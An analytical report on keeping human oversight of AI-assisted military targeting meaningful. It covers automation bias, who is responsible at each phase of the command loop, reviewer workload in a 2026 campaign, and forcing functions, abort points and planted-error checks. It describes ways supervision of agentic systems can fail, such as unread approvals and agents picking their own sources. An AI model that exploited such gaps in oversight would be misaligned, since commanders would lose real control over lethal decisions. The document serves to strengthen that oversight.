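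Older research into human supervision of machines found that more automation usually improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but also makes people slower to notice a failure and worse at recovering from it. People who only monitor a system take in information more passively and need time to work out what has happened before they can act. Explanations from the system sometimes help, but they sometimes make people trust it more than they should.

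In the review's example, an agent continuously proposes new tasks for military units as their condition changes. The number of proposals an officer must review depends on how fast the agent produces them, and officers have the least time for each one when the fighting is most intense. A commander cannot tell from the approval rate whether supervision is working, because the rate would rise to 99% if the agent became very good, but also if officers stopped reading the proposals. Richard and colleagues recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them, but this record is useful only if someone also establishes which proposals were wrong.

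A commander may choose freely among three options without knowing that the agents never consulted the source that would have ruled out all three. Agent Network's promise that commanders remain in charge of every decision does not address this problem. The number of agents also makes oversight harder. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes an unnamed defence intelligence security official, from outside the programme, who was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents. But the official also said that tracking each agent's performance is a major challenge, and thought that governing them all would be nearly impossible. This is one person's view of the whole department, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise of rigorous oversight.

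### From a screen in a classroom to a headquarters at war

The West Point results suggest that trained people resist bad advice, and the review of agentic testing suggests that supervision may fail, but they concern very different tasks. A cadet compared one picture with three features and could see all the relevant evidence. Someone supervising an agent may have to reconstruct dozens of steps through sources the agent selected. Success at the first task is therefore weak evidence of success at the second. The difference is greatest in orientation, where the evidence is hardest to see at a glance.

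The exercises and the experiments also support different habits. DASH 3 suggests that staff who face an unfamiliar problem should hesitate before replacing the best tool's plan with their own. In the aircraft study, the advice was no better than a coin toss, so anyone who could identify aircraft better than chance did best by ignoring it. Each habit is right for its own conditions, and to know which applies, a commander needs the tool's error rate on the kind of problem at hand.

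None of this work measured a senior commander under fire. The cadets worked alone, and their mistakes in identifying aircraft could not kill anyone. A general receives advice that several people have already accepted, which may make it look better supported than it is, as happened with the Patriot crews who misidentified the F/A-18. But a general also has decades of experience and can order a second look, which the cadets could not do in seven seconds. It is hard to say which influence would be stronger, or how either would change after weeks of little sleep and mostly correct recommendations.

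Researchers will never be able to experiment on generals in combat, but exercises could come much closer to that than they have. DASH 3 brought together operators, planning tools and people able to judge whether a plan was valid. If the organisers also scored the plan that each crew finally chose from the AI's options, they would learn how often people removed the tool's errors and how often they added their own.

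## Assigning responsibility at each phase

In the mistaken attacks from the Vincennes to the Minab school, the error usually began in sensing or orientation, the phases where military rules name the fewest responsible people. *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025) calls for "clear, enforceable lines of responsibility" for AI outputs in all four phases, but does not say which posts should hold that responsibility. A usable allocation must name those posts and state what each holder checks and passes on.

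### Published schemes for dividing the work

Dividing automation by phase is an older idea than military AI decision support. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four functions a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. These functions match the four phases of the command loop almost exactly. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do and can give them new work in coordinating with the machine.

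Researchers at the US National Defense University published two schemes in 2026. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) rank systems on five levels of autonomy. At level 1 the software only offers analysis and recommendations, and at level 2 it also ranks the options. At level 3 it carries out limited tasks while a human oversees it. At level 4 it selects and acts within a mission that humans have authorised, and at level 5 it adapts by itself, and humans control it only through testing, doctrine and policy. Annett and Giordano give a risk and a remedy for each level. At level 3, for example, the risk is passive monitoring, and the remedy is fixed points for intervention and compulsory reviews.

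In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) instead divide the work between humans and machines by phase. Machines would sense, orient and act at their own speed, within limits set by a human who supervises the whole cycle and makes the decision personally. They designed this division for cognitive warfare, the contest over how people perceive and decide, in which the situation keeps changing while a staff deliberates.

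Even when the decision is reserved for a human, the commander relies on facts that software has interpreted. On the scale in *Losing the Loop*, the supervisor of the other three phases is at about level 3, where passive monitoring is the main danger. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns in its human-factors guidance that awareness of a system's state "cannot be sustained passively", and says users should have meaningful tasks at every level of automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an older laboratory experiment in which people who had no part in implementation recovered less well when the machine failed.

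Both university proposals divide functions between humans and machines but give little detail on which human is responsible for each one. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) assigns responsibilities to specific roles in a sample table for teams of people and drone swarms. Interface engineers are responsible for showing uncertainty faithfully, operators for monitoring and intervening, the mission commander for objectives and acceptable risk, and the organisation for training and procedures. The principle is that responsibility should match a person's actual ability and authority. Longo wrote mainly about disaster response, and the table has no row for an intelligence officer who decides what a building is. This omission matters far more in targeting than in a search for flood survivors.

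*HADA* (2025), which describes a system for automated loan decisions in banking, uses a standard management chart to separate whoever performs a task from whoever is accountable for it. Software issues each decision, but a business manager is accountable for it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses a similar chart that lists stakeholders against the stages of a system's life, but leaves the cells empty because the right assignments differ between systems.

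### An allocation for the command loop

The table below draws on published schemes and US doctrine for its four phases, the accountable person behind a machine's output, the commander's authority over targeting, and most of the checks on target records. The two owners for sensing, the expiring signature, and the rules on handovers and vacant posts are new proposals. No armed force appears to have tested the whole arrangement.

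The "owner" of an output is the person accountable for whether it is fit for use in the next phase, even if software or subordinates produced it.

| | Sensing | Orientation | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI output | An object of a certain type at a certain place | What the object is, what it does and why forces may attack it | Ranked targets, weapons or plans | Tasking, aimpoints, or an attack under preset conditions |
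| Owner | Data owner and model-performance owner | Intelligence officer who signs the classification | Commander, with legal advice | Leader of the unit that executes |
| Must check | Date and quality of the data; error rate on such objects | Present use, from a source the software did not use | Lawfulness, civilian harm, open warnings, time allowed for checks | Whether the target still matches the order; whether an abort is possible |
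| Passes on | The image, its date, the model version, known weaknesses | Reasons, date of last check, doubts, contrary reports | Limits, expiry time, conditions for aborting | What the unit saw and did |
| Who may reject the output | Analyst or intelligence officer | Commander; the lawyer may object | Commander or a higher headquarters; the executing unit if the facts change | Crew or commander |
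| Record | Detections, corrections, sampled misses | Signature, sources opened, change requests | Advice, warnings and reasons for closing them | Orders, aborts, sensor recordings |

Sensing needs two owners because a bad detection can come from bad data or a bad model, and different people can fix each. The data owner, usually the officer who manages collection, is responsible for the date, place and quality of the data. The model-performance owner is responsible for how often the model errs on the objects and terrain the unit faces. An analyst can correct a wrong label on the screen, but an object the model missed has no label to correct. The model-performance owner therefore has to look for misses, for example by having people inspect a random sample of images in which the model found nothing. If they inspect 300 and find no missed object, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about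 1 in 100 such images contains one.

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) supports this kind of role. It compares opaque AI systems to combat assault dogs and argues that the systems, like the dogs, need handlers who work with them during training, on deployment and afterwards. A handler who had seen the model fail in training would know which of its labels to doubt in the field.

Orientation needs its own owner because a target's functional characteristics are "often difficult to discern", whereas the senses or sensors can generally detect its physical ones (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018). Voss, in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, identifies three legal judgements that depend on intelligence: whether the target is a military objective, whether the attack is proportionate, and which precautions would be effective. An error in the signed classification can make all three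 wrong.

US practice spreads this duty across organisations. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), the joint force is primarily responsible for developing targets and must ensure that intelligence from supporting organisations meets its needs. Only an approved "responsible producer" may change the controlled part of the target database, while other staff with the right accounts can only request changes. Targeting staff must check that the producer's description of a facility is current and accurate, and must revalidate target graphics every five years or, in a crisis, as quickly as possible before operations begin. The manual assumes that routine intelligence production may slow or stop in a crisis, which is when staff most need fresh checks. If those rules still applied in February 2026, the imagery behind the Minab strike, reportedly seven years old, was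 overdue for review unless someone had revalidated the graphic without a newer image.

A signature would make one officer responsible for bringing these checks together. It would lapse after a period that depends on how quickly the object's use can change. A runway might keep its classification for years, while a warehouse might need a check within days of an attack. When staff revalidate target material under the US manual, they add the new date and leave the original production date in place. That practice is worth keeping because it shows how old the underlying judgement is.

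*Joint Targeting Analyst*, a Department of Defense job description, shows how the target then reaches the commander. These analysts build the target folders, and senior analysts present candidates for vetting and the commander's approval. The job also includes writing damage reports after strikes. Someone other than the analyst who developed a target should assess the strike on it, because an analyst who identified a building as an ammunition store has a reason to conclude from the ruins that it was one.

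The commander is responsible for the decision, in line with the Joint Chiefs' description of targeting as "a command function". That includes responsibility for accepting the target, for the expected civilian harm and for any unresolved warnings. The commander is also responsible for the pace of work, because it determines how long everyone else has to check. The legal adviser is responsible for the quality of the advice but not for the decision. The commander does not need to repeat the intelligence officer's work, but has to see its date and any uncertainties in it.

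In the action phase, *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* calls for abort criteria and a clear line between human and machine authority. The executing unit is responsible for checking, as far as its sensors allow, that the target still matches the order. A helicopter crew may see patients at the door of the target building, but a ship's crew launching a cruise missile from hundreds of miles away cannot see the target, so it can be responsible only for entering the right target and using any means of abort it has. The commander should therefore require a more recent check of the target before such a launch.

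### Owners outside the loop

Many of the choices that affect responsibility are made before a system reaches a headquarters. Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) points out that organisations set a system's goals, acceptable risks and division of labour between humans and machines long before engineers begin coding. *Responsible by Design*, by GC REAIM, an international commission on military AI, likewise calls for building in legal and ethical compliance from the earliest stage.

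The people who make these early choices can easily pass responsibility on. Longo lists the likely excuses: designers say they built only an early framework, testers say they confirmed that the system met its requirements, managers say they relied on expert advice, and operators say the system acted autonomously. Each excuse may be true, but if the person was assigned a specific duty, an investigator can compare the excuse with that duty.

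- **The buyer** answers for defining the intended use and for a contract that requires the supplier to disclose known errors.
- **The tester** answers for stating which conditions the tests covered and which they left out.
- **The update authority**, the official who approves a new version of the model, answers for deciding whether old test results still apply and for telling every headquarters which version it has.
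- **The supplier** answers under the contract for disclosing and correcting errors. A named official must confirm that each warning reached the users, because a company cannot order a headquarters to read an annex.

Faster procurement will put these duties under pressure. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm research institute, examines efforts in Ukraine, the United States and Britain to buy military AI faster than traditional procurement allows. A buyer who shortens testing to meet a deadline should record which tests the testers skipped, so that the model-performance owner can look in the field for errors those tests might have caught.

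CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026) proposes a responsible AI officer in military units, who would document system flaws and user mistakes and report them to a higher authority, much as units already report accidents. The officer could connect a targeting cell with the distant people who test and update its software. The officer should not be held responsible for every software error, since they would lack the authority to correct most of them.

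### Handovers between phases

Anyone who passes on an AI output should include its date, its uncertainties and any unresolved warnings, and is responsible for anything they leave out. The recipient is then responsible for taking that information into account. Without this rule, an intelligence officer could say that the commander should have asked about problems, while the commander says that nobody mentioned any.

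If 90% of warnings survive each of four handovers, only about 66% reach the last person. A warning should therefore stay attached to the target record until a named person closes the warning and gives a reason. Anyone who summarises the record for a briefing may shorten the warning but not remove it.

### Decisions made in advance

In *Untying the OODA Loop*, a November essay from the US Army War College, White (2026) argues that the pursuit of speed is turning the command loop into a straight line from prediction to action. First, software merges sensing and orientation into a single "recognition" of the situation. Then it predicts what the enemy will do. In the last stage, the system acts as soon as a prediction passes a preset confidence score, with no further human decision. The commander only authorises the action in advance. White says air defences such as Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome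 already work this way.

With pre-authorisation, the commander still decides, but earlier. Whoever approves the conditions is responsible for every attack that meets them, including those that happen while that person is asleep. The model-performance owner is responsible for telling the commander how often the system errs at the chosen score. The executing unit is responsible for activating the system only in the approved place and for stopping it when the situation changes. If the system attacks outside its conditions even though the unit used it correctly, investigators should turn to the people who tested, updated and supplied it.

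White wants commanders to require near-certainty in an ambiguous crisis and to accept a lower score in fast defensive fighting, where delay can be fatal. That is sensible, but a score alone is a poor limit, because the share of attacks that are wrong also depends on how many real targets are in the area. Suppose that at a given score a system attacks 90% of the missile launchers it sees and 1% of the other vehicles. In an area with 100 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, it would attack 90 launchers and 9 other vehicles, so one attack in 11 would be wrong. In an area with only 10 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, it would attack 9 launchers and about 10 other vehicles, so more than half of its attacks would be wrong. A commander who moves the system from the first area to the second has made a new decision, even if the score stays the same.

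US doctrine already requires staff to anticipate time-sensitive targets, such as mobile missiles, and plan for them in advance. Under that doctrine, people still work through the steps of dynamic targeting once the target appears, whereas in White's last stage no human reviews the target again. Hepworth and colleagues keep some later human involvement through reporting triggers, which are events after which the machine must contact the commander. A pre-authorisation should therefore specify an area, a class of object, an expiry time and the events that return the decision to a human. Pre-authorisation is hard to justify for a fixed building, because people rarely have to decide within seconds whether to strike one.

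### Agents that choose their own sources

An agentic system that chooses its own sources combines sensing and orientation. The data owner cannot vouch for the agent's choice of one picture over another, and the intelligence officer cannot tell from the conclusion what the agent left out. Human staffs have a milder form of this problem. An expert Raska interviewed said that "we task our systems based on what we have already analysed", and that what people analyse depends on what they think they need to know. An agent can repeat this cycle many times before anyone reads the result. Once it has classified a building as an ammunition store, it may search for lorries and guards but never for patients, whose presence would suggest that the building is a hospital.

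The intelligence officer should be responsible for the agent's whole search, from the question to the classification. The sensing owners would approve the agent's sources beforehand and state the limits of each. Afterwards, the officer would receive a log of the sources the agent used and those it could have used but did not. If the officer cannot reconstruct the main steps in the time available, the result should count as a lead for further collection, not as a signed classification.

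This rule would take away much of the speed that makes agents attractive. A headquarters could reasonably relax it when an agent suggests where to send a drone next, because an error there usually wastes only a flight. It should not relax the rule when the agent's conclusion would put a building on a target list.

### Data from allies

US targeting standards allow allied producers to contribute target intelligence under a written agreement, but two allies may mean different things by the same label. NATO's targeting doctrine presumes, in case of doubt, that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that such a rule might demand more certainty than combat allows. Two allied analysts could therefore classify a clinic differently when its use is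 in doubt, without either getting the facts wrong.

The partner should answer for the accuracy and date of its data. An intelligence officer from the state carrying out the attack should then sign the classification again under that state's rules. Similarly, The Cove's draft script for legal officers includes the question of whether Australian rules of engagement permit the strike, regardless of the standard the partner's tool reflects.

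The Cove also proposes a flag for recommendations that rest on partner data, data of unknown origin or a recently updated model. The flag would change the documentation required and the trigger for a later review, but would not stop the strike. This is too weak when a building's use is in doubt, because a later review cannot help the people inside. The flag should also require one check against evidence from outside the partner's system. If the partner refuses to reveal a secret source, the officer can look for other evidence or decline to sign.

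### A warehouse that has become a clinic

In a hypothetical example, intelligence staff correctly record a warehouse as an enemy ammunition store in 2021. The enemy leaves in 2024, and a charity opens a clinic in the building. In 2026, software recommends the building as a target, and a strike kills nine patients. Any of three failures could have led to these deaths.

The day before the strike, a drone photographs the building with ambulances parked outside. The model was trained mostly on pictures of white ambulances, so it misses the local green ones and reports no change. The model-performance owner is responsible first if nobody had checked for such misses, or if the owner knew of the weakness and did not report it. The intelligence officer is also responsible if he or she relied only on the lack of an alert when signing. But if the sampling was sound and the officer had consulted a usually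 reliable informant, who wrongly said the ammunition was still there, everyone may have taken proper care, in which case nobody would deserve blame. The armed force would still have to explain the error and correct the model.

In a case of outdated target data, the model marks the ambulances correctly, but nobody compares the detection with the target record, which still dates from 2021. The intelligence officer who signed without checking how the building is now used is the first person responsible. If an analyst had sent a change request and the producer responsible for the record didn't read it, the producer is also responsible, while the analyst has done what the job required. The commander is responsible if the briefing showed the 2021 date and the commander did not question it, or if the pace of work left no time to check.

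In one scenario, an intelligence officer declines to sign off on a target and attaches a note saying it may have been in medical use since 2024. The commander reads the note but approves the target anyway to reach the day's planned number of strikes. The commander bears primary responsibility. The lawyer is responsible for the legal advice if they saw the note and did not object. The crew is responsible only if it still had time to abort and had either received the warning or could see the patients.

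| Version | Answers first | May also answer | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | Model-performance owner | Intelligence officer; tester or supplier who knew of the weakness | Sampled misses, test results, sources opened |
| Stale label | Intelligence officer | Responsible producer; commander who set the pace | Signature, date of last check, change requests |
| Ignored warning | Commander | Lawyer; crew, if it knew and could abort | The warning, who saw it, and the reason for closing it |

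These answers concern task responsibility, not criminal liability.

### One commander or several owners

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) states the traditional view that the human user who makes the decision is "ultimately responsible", but it also holds engineers responsible for the methods they develop. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* likewise assigns ultimate responsibility to the commander.

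If a single commander is answerable, victims and investigators know whom to ask, and the commander has a strong reason to demand error rates and slow down a cell that is rushing. The commander also usually has the most power to stop an attack before it begins.

But in the missed-detection version, the commander would take the blame for a weakness nobody had reported. The person who could have found it by sampling a few hundred images would have no duty to check. The single-commander view also fits poorly with how targeting works. Longo cites a 2019 analysis by Merel Ekelhof, which found that even without autonomous systems, no single person fully controls the steps from finding a target to assessing the strike.

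Sharing responsibility can make people careless, however, because each person may rely on the others. Suppose that four people check a target independently and each has a 50% chance of noticing an error. Together they would miss only about 6% of errors. If each person relaxes because three others are checking, and each person's chance falls to 20%, they would miss about 41%. One careful person who notices 70% of errors would miss only 30%. Adding signatories helps only if each one checks something different.

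For this reason, the allocation gives each output its own owner instead of making everyone jointly responsible for the strike. The commander is responsible for the decision and for ensuring that the posts under their command are filled by people who have enough time to do the work. If a post is empty, its duties should pass to whoever left it empty. Under that rule, the officials who cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one would have taken on the duties that the remaining person could not perform.

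To avoid scapegoating, investigators should start with the owner of the phase where the error entered and apply the four tests of authority, information, time and competence. If the owner lacked any of these, investigators should then examine whoever withheld it. Scharf and Bazzy try to hold developers and procurement officers responsible by treating them as commanders. Giving those people specific duties achieves part of the same aim without pretending that they command troops, but it cannot create criminal liability where the law provides none.

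These assignments mainly take staff time. An intelligence officer who needs 20 minutes to check a building can sign 30 classifications in a ten-hour shift. A headquarters that wants to strike 300 buildings a day would need ten such officers, or would have to strike fewer buildings. *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* argues that no single standard of responsible use fits every operation. A small unit could reasonably make one person responsible for both the data and the model's performance. The commander should not also sign the classification, because the person under most pressure to strike would then be the only one checking what the building is.

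## Keeping the power to override usable in practice

Anyone with the right to reject an AI output at a given phase also needs the means to do so. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) calls for safeguards that preserve the authority to override, particularly when time is short.

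### How many reviewers a campaign needs

US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran between February 28 and April 6, 2026, according to US Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). That is an average of 342 a day.

| Time per target | Reviewer-hours per day | Reviewers needed on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90 seconds | 8.6 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 57 | 5 |
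| 30 minutes | 171 | 15 |

If each review took 90 seconds, one officer could formally hold a veto over every strike in the campaign. Ninety seconds is long enough to read a label and glance at one image, but too short to compare images from several years or ask an analyst what a note means. Fifteen reviewers is a small number for an armed force with more than 100,000 Maven users, though that assumes no breaks and only one reviewer per target. Busy days would need more. At 30 minutes per target, the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 42 reviewers. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, and 500 targets would take 21 reviewers.

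Suppose 1% of the 13,000 target records were wrong, an invented rate because nobody has published the real one. That would make 130 wrong targets. Even with a human approving every strike, 26 of them would get through if careful reviewers caught 80%, and 104 would get through if hurried reviewers caught 20%.

According to CSIS, the first day's total was ten times what US forces could manage before Maven. With the same number of reviewers, each target would get a tenth of the time. Central Command also had fewer people to check for danger to civilians. Hvylya's *Hegseth Slashes Pentagon Civilian Protection Staff by 90%*, citing The Economist, reports that the command's civilian-harm team shrank to a third of its former size, with the heaviest cuts among planners and staff in strike cells. Other reports say the team fell from ten people to one.

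Even experts with the evidence in front of them often fail to use a veto. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. They were free to disagree with the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. Real products should make fewer mistakes than this simulated one, so the size of the drop may not carry over to practice.

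### Limits on volume and a minimum review time

A headquarters can cap its daily strikes at the number its staff can review. Ten reviewers who work 12-hour shifts and spend 30 minutes on each target would have a cap of 240. The cap prevents software from adding targets faster than people can check them, but it requires extra staff or delays strikes.

A minimum review time would instead apply to each decision. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The group wants Congress to write this into law, as it also recommends in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), with waivers for operational commanders and an exemption for time-critical defensive systems.

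The figure comes mostly from studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers cannot build even a minimal picture of what is happening, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. The group bases the upper limit on research in which ten-second delays in updating positions made it harder to tell friend from foe. That research examined delayed data rather than time spent thinking, so it is weak evidence that a longer review does harm.

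Five seconds might help someone supervising an air-defence battery, but it would do almost nothing for decision support. Reviewing all 342 daily targets at five seconds each would take less than half an hour. The group presents five seconds as a minimum and expects longer reviews where many civilians are present. It also says the operator of the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute, which suggests that a short delay is not enough for people trained to trust the system.

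Wilbanks and Chappell found that none of the Senate's 2026 bills addresses the consequences of pace or specifies how much time an operator needs. They add that the US military tends to resist limits on pace. The Lieber Institute essay on deciding with AI systems considers time restrictions useful but probably insufficient, because users tend not to notice errors that match their own assumptions. For example, software may flag a disabled civilian's unusual gait as a threat, and an operator who also finds the gait suspicious will not question the flag, however long they must wait. Reviewers also need a task to do during any minimum review time, because they can otherwise just wait it out.

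### Judging before seeing the advice

One such task is to record a judgement before the AI's answer appears. In sensing, the software could mark a spot on an image but hide the word "launcher" until the analyst has written down what they see. In orientation, an officer could describe a building's present use from the latest image before seeing its classification. Someone who saw the playground at Minab without a military label might well have called the building a school.

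Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt automatic acceptance of advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several on 199 people recruited online. Some made people decide or wait before they saw the advice. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI with 75% accuracy made suggestions and explained them.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
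|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced the harm from wrong advice but did not remove it, since people without AI did much better on the questions where the AI was wrong. Forcing also made no real difference to overall accuracy. Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, so a headquarters that chooses software by user satisfaction may get a design that makes errors harder to catch.

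A more recent trial, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), gave trainee teachers in China 12 classroom problems, with good AI advice on half and misleading advice on the other half. Some judged each problem before seeing the advice, and others saw the advice first. When the advice was misleading, those who judged first had about 1.9 times the others' odds of answering correctly. When it was good, their odds were about 18% lower. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real loss.

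Experts show the same trade-off. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who saw the AI's findings from the start reported 71% of the conditions it flagged, while those who first made a provisional diagnosis reported 65%. The second group did better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right. Both groups took about 190 seconds per case on average, so judging first added no measurable time. But the second group revised only 5% of the findings on which they and the AI disagreed. An analyst who has already identified a vehicle as a water lorry may be equally slow to accept that it is a launcher.

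Cognitive forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing methods failed to reduce bias among 373 participants judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants who do not enjoy demanding thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that users often find the most effective designs frustrating and that too much disruption can reduce performance. Most of these tasks put the relevant evidence on the screen, so forcing probably suits images better than intelligence fused from many sources.

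### Source, age and expired records

A target record can show the source of its information, the date of the newest image and the date a person last checked the classification. Once the record expires, the software can refuse to pass the target on until someone checks it again or a named officer signs a waiver with a reason. This addresses the failure at Minab, where commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence. A block is harder to ignore than a warning because someone has to act to clear it, and that person's name stays on the record.

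No published trial has compared the two for targeting, and waivers can become routine. If 300 of a day's records have expired, an officer who signs each waiver in ten seconds can clear them all in 50 minutes. The rule should therefore ban batch waivers, require the officer to open the newest image before signing, and require the number of waivers to be reported to the next higher headquarters. Some lawful strikes will be delayed until a new image is available.

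The US military has already taken steps in this direction. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, relaying a Bloomberg report from September 2026, describes dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. The system now flags inconsistencies and helps analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use, and the military has added more open-source information and stricter rules for refreshing planned targets. But Maven cannot correct the official intelligence databases, so an error that one analyst spots may remain there for the next user. The Decoder mentions another proposal, to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps. That might have revealed the school, but public maps contain errors, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school. A mismatch should therefore trigger a human check without changing the classification.

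None of this helps when information never reaches the reviewer's screen. At Minab, an analyst's 2019 note was stored in a tool that was not linked to the target database, so even a reviewer with unlimited time and full authority would have had no reason to suspect that building more than any other. In the earlier example, if the evidence against 50 of the 130 wrong records existed only in unconnected tools, reviewers who judged the displayed evidence perfectly would still miss those 50. The remedy is to connect the tools and list the sources nobody has searched.

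### Alternatives, uncertainty and explanations

An analyst who sees the label "launcher 55%, water tanker 40%" has something specific to look for, while one who sees only "launcher" is more likely to just accept or reject it. The percentages help only if they reflect current conditions. Wilbanks and Chappell report that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. An operator who relied on the 60% figure during a snowstorm would think the system was twice as accurate as it was.

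Software can also use uncertainty to direct scarce reviewers' attention. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a human for further review, but this would miss errors the system makes with high confidence. The record for the Minab school might have passed such a filter, since it had for years listed the building as part of a base.

Explaining an AI system's recommendations can increase misplaced trust in them. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, even wrong ones. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For example, an outline around the shape that the model identified as a launch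 tube is easy to check, because an analyst can see at once whether the shape is a water tank. But to check a paragraph saying that the vehicle's movements are "consistent with a missile unit", the analyst would have to repeat the analysis. CSET warns that large language models can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept bad recommendations.

For agentic systems, a list of steps that the user can edit may work better than a written summary. *AI Watchdog* describes a data-analysis tool that broke its work into an editable list of subgoals and assumptions, which made users better at checking and steering it. However, the list takes longer to read as the number of steps grows.

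### Planted errors and the rate of rejection

Supervisors rarely know which real recommendations were wrong, so they cannot tell how many their staff missed. They can estimate the share missed by planting errors. If a cell receives 50 planted errors over a month and catches 40, its catch rate is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. Planted errors also give practice with wrong labels to staff who have seen only correct ones.

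Strong evidence shows that people miss planted errors, as the radiologists did, but the evidence that regular planting makes them better at catching real ones is much weaker. Planting also adds work. If 5% of 342 daily records are false, reviewing those false records at 30 minutes each takes more than eight hours. The software must also remove every false record before it can reach a weapon. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found studies in which trust declined significantly after users saw errors, even though the system was performing as expected. Supervisors should therefore tell staff afterwards which errors they planted and how often the system really fails.

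A proper record includes the person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording all three when doctors use AI, and examining cases where a doctor changed a right judgement to a wrong one as well as useful corrections. The Senate bills are weaker on this point because, as Wilbanks and Chappell note, most of their monitoring rules cover technical failures and few require reports on failures such as overreliance.

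The overall rejection rate cannot replace this record. Suppose two cells each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each rejects 50. The first cell rejects 45 wrong recommendations and 5 correct ones, while the second rejects 5 wrong ones and 45 correct ones. Both have a rejection rate of 5%, but the second cell approves nine times as many wrong recommendations. If a commander ordered both to reject 10%, the first would have to reject at least 50 correct recommendations instead of 5.

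People also differ too much for one rate to suit them all. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group made up mostly of nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations and needed to reject more of them. The same article describes an experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied mostly on their own judgement and may have needed to accept more of the AI's good advice.

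### Abort points and manual fallback

An abort point is a planned moment at which someone must confirm that an attack should continue. For an aircraft, it might come just before the crew releases the bomb, but for a cruise missile with no link to its crew, it has to come before launch. An abort point helps when the facts change after approval, provided the person confirming receives new information, because asking a crew to confirm the same label again only adds delay.

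Abort points can also apply to a whole system. Foreign Policy In Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* proposes suspending an AI system from comparable missions, pending independent review, when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm. This would prevent the same fault from causing a second disaster. An enemy might fake such evidence to shut the system down, so the rule needs a quick first test of credibility and a narrow definition of "comparable".

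Suspension is a realistic choice only if the staff can still work without the software. Twenty people cannot do by hand what once took 2,000, so a fallback plan has to specify which targets they would drop. The staff also have to practise working manually. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports concern that doctors who rely on AI lose skills, and the Air France crew shows how dangerous it is when people must suddenly take over a task they seldom do. Senators Kelly and Tom Cotton have proposed a bill, the WARP Act, that would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects the skills of its personnel. CSET recommends examinations for operators involved in lethal operations and regular certification for their units, and these examinations could include a shift with the software switched off. Manual practice slows work during each exercise, and the evidence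 for it in targeting comes from accidents and analogies.

### Protecting people who refuse

Refusing a target is riskier for an officer than approving one. A refusal is visible at once and may annoy a superior who wants the strike, while a mistaken approval may never be discovered. If the officer must also justify refusals but not approvals, approving is the easiest choice.

A headquarters could require the same short reason for approving a target as for refusing one. It could also hold a refused target until a more senior person approves it, so that one officer's doubt delays a strike but doesn't permanently block it. Superiors should not count refusals made in good faith against anyone's promotion. The Senate's version of the defence bill would require training in how to question, override or disengage military AI, but training does little for an officer who expects to be punished for doing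 so.

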